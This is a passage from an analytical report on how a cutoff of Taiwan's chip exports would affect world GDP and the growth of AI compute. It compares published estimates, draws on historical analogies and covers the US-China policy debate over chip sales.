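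The chip shortage of 2021 is a closer match. Demand for electronics had jumped during the pandemic, while a drought in Taiwan and a fire at a chip plant limited supply. Some of the missing chips normally sold for a few cents each. S&P Global Mobility, a firm that tracks the car industry, later estimated that the shortage cut production by more than 9.5 million vehicles, or roughly one in ten of those that carmakers would otherwise have built that year.

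Carmakers ran out of chips, and the shortage lasted well beyond a few months, even though vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars were held up for lack of a few dollars' worth of chips. If scarce chips quickly went to their most valuable uses, carmakers should have been among the last to run out. This is a reason not to discount the headline figures for mature chips much in the first year.

The 2021 car chip shortage doesn't show that output falls one for one with chip supply. World chip production was growing that year, and carmakers ran short because other buyers' orders were ahead of theirs. Carmakers also adapted by keeping their chips for expensive models and selling some cars without features such as heated seats, so their revenue fell by less than the number of cars they sold. A Taiwan cutoff would cause a much larger shortage and hit all buyers at once, leaving less room for such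 adjustments.

### Expensive chips and missing chips

Lin Jones and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission examined how a disruption would affect prices in a 2023 working paper, *U.S. Exposure to the Taiwanese Semiconductor Industry*. Taiwan makes 44.2% of the logic chips that the United States imports, according to a summary by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. The paper estimates that a major disruption would raise the price American buyers pay by 59%, and that American plants could increase their output by 5% at most.

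For a product in which chips are 5% of the cost, a 59% rise in chip prices adds only about 3% to the total. The loss of GDP would be a small fraction of Bloomberg's estimate if that were the only effect, but this requires that everyone willing to pay 59% more can get chips. If the whole 44% went missing and the elasticity were 0.2, the constant-elasticity formula gives a price about 18 times its old level relative to other inputs. For the price to rise by just 59%, the elasticity would have to be about 1.3, or other countries would have to replace much of the missing supply. Neither is likely in the first year if Taiwan's chips disappear from the whole world market.

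The trade commission's figure also covers only chips imported on their own. AEI's *how does semiconductor trade work* explains that many others arrive inside finished goods, such as phones and computers, because Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers send them to China for assembly. That is partly why the United States imported only $4 billion of chips from China in 2023, and less than $1 billion from South Korea. A cutoff would also reduce the supply of these finished goods, so American exposure is larger than chip import figures indicate.

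A tariff is a clearer example of chips that cost more but remain available. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) estimates that a 50% American tariff on imported chips would cost 0.4% of GDP in the first year. Bloomberg Economics expects a year-long blockade to cost the United States 3.2%, eight times as much. The comparison is rough, since Bloomberg's figure includes tariffs and falling markets as well as missing chips. But it suggests how low the estimate could go if chips became expensive but factories could still get enough to keep running. The price-based figures are a better guide to the later years of a cutoff, once other producers have expanded, than to the year Bloomberg models.

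### How long stocks would last

Bloomberg Economics expects manufacturers' stocks of chips to last for weeks, while McKinsey's study allowed for several months. Partial deliveries would widen this gap, because stocks only have to cover the missing supply. If 40% of deliveries still arrived, four weeks' worth of chips would keep a factory at full output for nearly seven weeks, and three months' worth would do so for five months.

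In a year-long cutoff, three months' stock would reduce a 60% shortage to 35% over the year. In a three-month blockade, the same stock would prevent the shortage. Bloomberg's cuts in a blockade almost match the capacity that the model removes, so they barely allow for stocks. If McKinsey is right about how much stock companies hold, Bloomberg's blockade figure is too high, and scaling it down to a short blockade exaggerates the damage even more.

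Stocks of chips lower the estimated loss, but probably by less than a calculation from average stock levels would show. A company with six months' supply of most chips but two weeks' supply of one may have to stop production within a month. Firms that expect a shortage also order more than they need, which leaves less for everyone else.

### Germany without Russian gas

Economists in Germany had a similar argument about natural gas in 2022. Russia had supplied more than half of the country's gas before invading Ukraine, and industry leaders warned that the economy would collapse if the supply stopped. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues, whose work Elliott and Jackson cite, tried a range of elasticities and expected a sudden stop of Russian energy imports to cost between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. The most pessimistic forecasts, which assumed much less substitution, reached about 12%.

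Russia stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August 2022. The German economy still grew that year, and it shrank by less than 1% in 2023. Households and companies used less gas, importers bought more from Norway and shipped in more by tanker, and some chemical firms imported ammonia instead of making it, which takes a lot of gas. The winter was also mild. Forecasters who assumed that industries could not change their mix of inputs missed most of these responses, which is the best reason to suspect that estimates of the loss from a chip shortage are also too high.

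Chips would be harder to replace than Russian gas was. Norwegian gas burns as well as Russian gas, but a Samsung processor won't work in a phone designed around one from TSMC. Germany could also outbid other countries for gas already on the world market. A Taiwan cutoff would cause a worldwide chip shortage, and a country that bought more would leave less for others. Importing the finished product, as the chemical firms did, wouldn't help much either, because factories abroad would be short of the same chips. The German experience is therefore a reason to lower the headline figures, but by much less than the 12% forecast overstated Germany's loss.

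### Closed sea lanes without lost chips

A conflict would disrupt shipping as well as chip supply, and a model by Veetil and Vemmarath helps to separate the two effects. It covers trade among 87 economies in intermediate inputs, the goods that companies buy to make other goods. In their scenario, sea passages close for a year, but a tenth of the affected sea traffic continues. Ships take longer routes where they exist, and buyers and sellers look for new partners. Goods that travel by air, including Taiwan's chips, keep moving. In European customs records for 2019, 73% of the electronics trade with overseas partners went by air.

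If chips can still leave Taiwan by air, closing the waters around the island would do little damage to the world economy. Veetil and Vemmarath estimate that closing the Taiwan, Luzon, Malacca and Korea straits together would cut world GDP by about 0.4%. Ships can avoid the Taiwan and Luzon straits by sailing east of Taiwan, which adds only about 300 nautical miles to voyages of several thousand. If the routes east of Taiwan and around Malacca were also closed, the loss would rise to about 3.5% of world GDP, with Taiwan losing 16.9% of its output and Vietnam 19.2%.

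The chip assumption therefore matters most in the blockade scenario. Bloomberg Economics puts the loss there at 5.3% of world GDP, and diverted shipping could explain only a small part of it. The rest must come mainly from missing chips, tariffs and financial markets, so the total would be much smaller if firms could replace the chips. In a war that also closed the alternative shipping routes, the world could lose around 3.5% of GDP even if no factory ran out of Taiwanese chips. That loss would overlap with the loss from missing chips, so adding the two would count some of it twice.

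The same model gives a much larger result for the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, which Iran shut at the end of February 2026. Ship transits fell by 96% between February and March. Veetil and Vemmarath calculate that a year-long closure would cost 2.8% of world GDP, although the intermediate goods that normally pass through it are worth only about 1%. Pipelines that bypass the strait would reduce the loss by up to half. These losses are model estimates for a sustained closure, not measurements of what the 2026 closure cost.

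Closing Hormuz costs more than closing the East Asian passages because ships have no way around it and other oil producers have little spare output. South Korea sells almost nothing through the strait, yet it loses about 10% of its GDP because its refineries and power plants run short of fuel. Like Gulf oil, Taiwan's chips are hard to buy elsewhere, so the loss could easily exceed the value of the missing chips, even with the model's fairly generous elasticity of 0.5.

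That supports the direction of the large estimates more than their size. In the Hormuz calculation, each dollar of blocked trade costs the world about $2.80, including the effects on other industries. Bloomberg's blockade scenario implies a direct loss of at least $1.8 trillion in the chip-using sectors alone, or more than $14 for every dollar TSMC earned in 2025. Elliott and Jackson get a ratio of ten to one assuming no substitution. A ratio as high as Bloomberg's is possible while factories stand idle but would be hard to sustain for a full year, because firms would redesign products and give the remaining chips to the buyers who needed them most.

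## What would a cutoff do to AI compute, and do the estimates count it?

AI chips would be among the hardest products to replace if Taiwan's exports stopped. Existing data centres would keep running, so AI services would not disappear. But the world's AI compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, would almost stop growing. It has been more than doubling every year. On current figures, a year without Taiwan's production would leave it nearly 60% below the level it would otherwise have reached. The GDP estimates include part of the lost hardware production but few of its consequences.

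### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one unit. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large processors to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication. The memory has to sit right beside the processors because data would otherwise arrive too slowly to keep them busy.

A foundry makes the processors on silicon discs called wafers about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Advanced packaging, which joins the processors to their memory, follows about eight weeks later. Most AI chips use TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

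| Step | Main producers | Production outside Taiwan in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors (3 to 5 nanometres) | TSMC, about 90% | TSMC's first Arizona plant, Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of it, chiefly in South Korea |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, nearly all | None at TSMC's own plants |

Epoch's 90% is TSMC's share of world production, including its Arizona output, so Taiwan's share is somewhat lower. It is still well above the 62% that Bloomberg Economics uses for advanced logic chips, probably because Bloomberg counts a broader range of chips. Epoch's figure is the better guide for AI chips because it covers the manufacturing generations they use.

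Packaging is an even tighter constraint than processors. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM for their AI chips, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. In an emergency, foundries outside Taiwan could make more AI processors by making fewer phone processors. Little packaging capacity could be diverted from other products in this way, because AI chips already use nearly all of it.

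### What Arizona can and cannot make

TSMC's first Arizona plant has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and the City of Phoenix reports that its share of usable chips is comparable to Taiwan's. The plant is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). It also makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors, but Mickle reports that these still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, so they would be unusable in a cutoff.

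Packaging in the United States is at least a year away. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building another nearby, which I-Connect007 expected to open in 2027 or 2028. In June 2026 the two companies signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging in Arizona, according to Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*. TSMC also keeps adding capacity in Taiwan, where a small city in Chiayi county is becoming one of the largest packaging bases in the world, according to Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

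Once advanced chips can be packaged in the US, TSMC's Phoenix site might be able to match the world's 2025 supply of AI processors if it made nothing else. AI chips used 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, which is about 400,000 a year or 33,000 a month, and TSMC expects the site to produce tens of thousands a month. However, Apple and other customers would have to give up their share, and demand has grown since 2025.

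TSMC is adding processor plants in Arizona, but slowly. It finished the structure of its second plant there in 2025 and plans volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. The third plant should follow by the end of the decade. TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in the state. It broke ground on a fifth plant on December 4, 2026, but gave no production date.

Packaging may be quicker to rebuild than chip fabrication. Epoch's figures imply that CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while a new chip plant takes two to three years to build. But TSMC achieved that growth in Taiwan, with its engineers and suppliers nearby. Intel has its own packaging method, but a designer would have to rework a chip made for CoWoS before Intel could package it.

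### How far compute would fall behind

A cutoff stops new chips from arriving but leaves the installed ones in place. If AI compute would have grown by a factor g over the year, and Taiwan supplies a share t of the additions, then

growth with a cutoff = 1 + (1 − t) × (g − 1).

If AI compute would otherwise have tripled in a year and Taiwan supplies 90% of the additions, losing that supply means compute grows only 1.2-fold and ends the year 60% below its expected level.

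Growth is now a little slower than that. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to its latest figures. If additions keep growing at that rate, a stock of 1 at the start of 2025 grows to 3 by the end of that year, 8 by the end of 2026 and about 20 by the end of 2027. That makes g about 2.6 for 2027.

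Taiwan's share of additions, however, is probably higher than 90%, because almost every chip needs Taiwanese packaging. The main exception is Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which makes its AI chips in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of the world's AI compute. Huawei therefore adds only 2% or 3% of the total. Allowing for a few smaller producers, 95% is a reasonable figure for Taiwan.

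| Assumptions | Growth of AI compute | Shortfall against the expected level |
|---|---|---|
| Would have tripled; Taiwan supplies 90% | 1.2-fold | 60% |
| Would have grown 2.6-fold; Taiwan supplies 95% | 1.08-fold | 58% |
| As above, and every chip already packaged gets out | 1.23-fold | 53% |
| As in the second row, but chips last only three years | 1.01-fold | 60% |
| As in the second row, for two years | 1.28-fold over two years | 81% |

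The third row allows for chips that TSMC had already packaged when the cutoff began. These amount to about eight weeks of supply, or 10% of what the year would have added. Some would still be in Taiwan, so the row is a best case. The last row assumes that producers elsewhere keep expanding 2.5-fold a year but that no large packaging plant opens outside Taiwan. In the central case, AI compute grows as much in a year of cutoff as it normally would in one month.

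The shortfall depends mostly on how fast compute would have grown, and Taiwan's exact share makes little difference. Measuring only raw processing power may understate the loss. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on how fast chips move data, grew 4.6-fold. If the 4.6-fold figure describes growth in the whole stock, a cutoff would leave this capacity 74% below its expected level.

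### Old chips, Korean memory and better software

AI chips last several years, though exactly how long is disputed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Their lifetime normally has little effect on the total stock, because most of the chips are new. If the stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year, the average since 2022, less than 1% of it would be retired in the first year of a cutoff if chips last five years, and about 7% if they last three. Retiring 7% would offset nearly all of what the rest of the world could add.

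The losses would accelerate after that. If chips lasted three years, another fifth of the original stock would go in the second year and most of the remainder in the third. But owners would probably keep old chips running much longer than usual. They often retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and few newer ones would be available.

A war would also threaten the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only three companies make it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron, an American company, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. In the first year, a memory shortage would change little, because memory can't be used without packaging, which would already have stopped. Later, a war that closed South Korea's ports could delay the recovery even if Arizona made enough processors, because American packaging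 plants could open on time and have no memory to package.

Better software would offset part of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running an AI model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the low end, 8% more compute could do nearly ten times as much work of the same quality by the end of the year. But some of the decline comes from newer chips, and that part would stop. Most of the software improvements would also have happened without a cutoff, so a cutoff would still leave the world with much less AI capacity than it would otherwise have had.

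The shortage would most affect the companies that train the largest models. They have increased the compute used in training about fivefold a year since 2020. If the world's total AI compute barely grew, they could keep up that pace only by taking over chips now used for other work. The top AI companies use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could take over some, but at that pace they would soon run out of chips to take.

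### What the GDP estimates leave out

Bloomberg's trade data are for 2022, when the AI industry was much smaller than it is now. Epoch's estimates for that year add up to about $10 billion of Nvidia AI chips. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is a yearly rate of roughly $430 billion in data-centre revenue. The comparison is loose because Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment, but the growth is very large either way.

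The lost AI spending would still add only modestly to Bloomberg's total. If the firms that supply Nvidia's parts stood idle too, losing all $430 billion would cost about 0.4% of world GDP. Buildings, power equipment and other companies' AI chips would also go unbought. If they were worth as much again, the direct loss would be around 0.8% of world GDP, compared with 5.3% for Bloomberg's whole blockade scenario. Bloomberg already counts some of this loss, because it cuts the output of the computer and electronics sector, which includes AI servers.

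Bloomberg's model does not include cloud computing and AI services among the sectors that use chips. This omission matters less in a short cutoff because a cloud company, unlike a car factory, can keep serving its existing customers without new chips. It still loses potential new business, and customers pay more for the available capacity.

The effect of falling share prices is harder to estimate. Bloomberg Economics warns of a slump in investment as well as a larger market crash. If TSMC's ten largest customers, together worth $14 trillion, lost half their value, shareholders would lose $7 trillion. Studies suggest American households spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. On that basis, annual spending would fall by $210 billion, or 0.2% of world GDP. Bloomberg's financial shock already includes falling share prices, so only part of the $210 billion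 would add to its estimate.

A credit crisis would do more harm. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building. If the chips for half-built data centres never arrived, lenders could be left with loans against buildings that earn nothing. The five companies would be partly protected because they own about 71% of the world's AI compute, which would become scarcer and more valuable. Smaller firms that borrowed to build their first data centres would not have that protection.

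None of the GDP estimates puts a value on slower AI progress. If AI raises productivity as much as its developers expect, a year of lost growth in compute would reduce output for years after the cutoff ended. A first-year figure can't include those later losses, and nobody knows how large they would be.

### Would the United States or China lose more?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that losing Taiwan's chips would hurt the West more than China. The United States has received 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and China only about 10%. US export controls have also kept China from buying the best chips, which gives it a reason to build its own.

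Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China. After a normal year of 2.6-fold growth, the United States would have 187 units and China 26. In a cutoff, the United States would stay near 72, while Huawei's output would raise China to about 14. American compute would be 61% below its expected level and Chinese compute about 47% below, which supports the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But the United States would still have five times as much compute as China.

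The length of that lead would depend on how fast each country expanded production. If the United States added no production and Huawei doubled its output every year, China would overtake the United States in the fifth year. Both assumptions favour China, because American packaging plants should open well before then and Huawei relies on foreign memory. Epoch expects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output would fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

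*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that the United States might keep much of its lead because China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute. It adds that in a conflict the United States would almost certainly stop selling China chips and crack down on smuggling. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate. The post presents its conclusion as uncertain and calls for proper modelling of how fast each country could expand.

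The post counts TSMC's Arizona plant and Intel among America's remaining sources, which is too optimistic for the first year or two, when there would be nowhere to package Arizona's AI processors. It also raises the possibility that China would use a blockade to bargain for looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology. China could then gain compute without capturing any plants.

China could suffer a deeper recession than the United States even if it lost less AI capacity, because it makes far more of the world's phones, appliances and machinery. Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the American one. Bloomberg's blockade scenario gives almost the same ratio, with GDP losses of 8.9% for China and 3.2% for the United States.

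### Should China depend on TSMC?

Technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that this imbalance puts TSMC in danger. If only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, he reasons, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC's plants, which it could do with missiles, without invading. He would therefore let China buy Nvidia's chips and let Huawei order from TSMC, so that an attack would also cut off China's own supply. To keep China dependent on TSMC, he would ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese plants.

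Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling chips to China and has compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also treats America's larger stock of chips as an advantage worth protecting. Every chip sold to China narrows that advantage immediately, but the deterrent works only if China's leaders weigh AI heavily when they decide whether to attack. The LessWrong post gives a reason to doubt they would, since a conflict could easily begin over sovereignty before either government took advanced AI seriously.

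Thompson considers TSMC's slow investment in new plants a more immediate risk than a cutoff. The company's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI chips took off, and the resulting shortage has already cost cloud companies revenue. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, but most of that will not produce chips until 2028 or later. TSMC is cautious because a plant without orders loses a lot of money, and Thompson argues that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make it build faster. Customers are unlikely to pay for a second supplier just to insure against losing Taiwan's chips, but if they paid for one to get more chips, they would also depend less on Taiwan.

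Recent history partly supports him. Mickle reports that American chip companies ignored years of official warnings about Taiwan because chips made in the United States cost over 25% more. But pressures other than competition have also moved production. TSMC expanded its Arizona plans after the Trump administration threatened tariffs on chips, and Elon Musk ordered Tesla chips from Samsung's Texas plant partly out of concern about an attack on Taiwan. Even so, SEMI, a chip industry association, expects the United States to produce only 10% of the world's chips in 2030, about the same share as in 2020.
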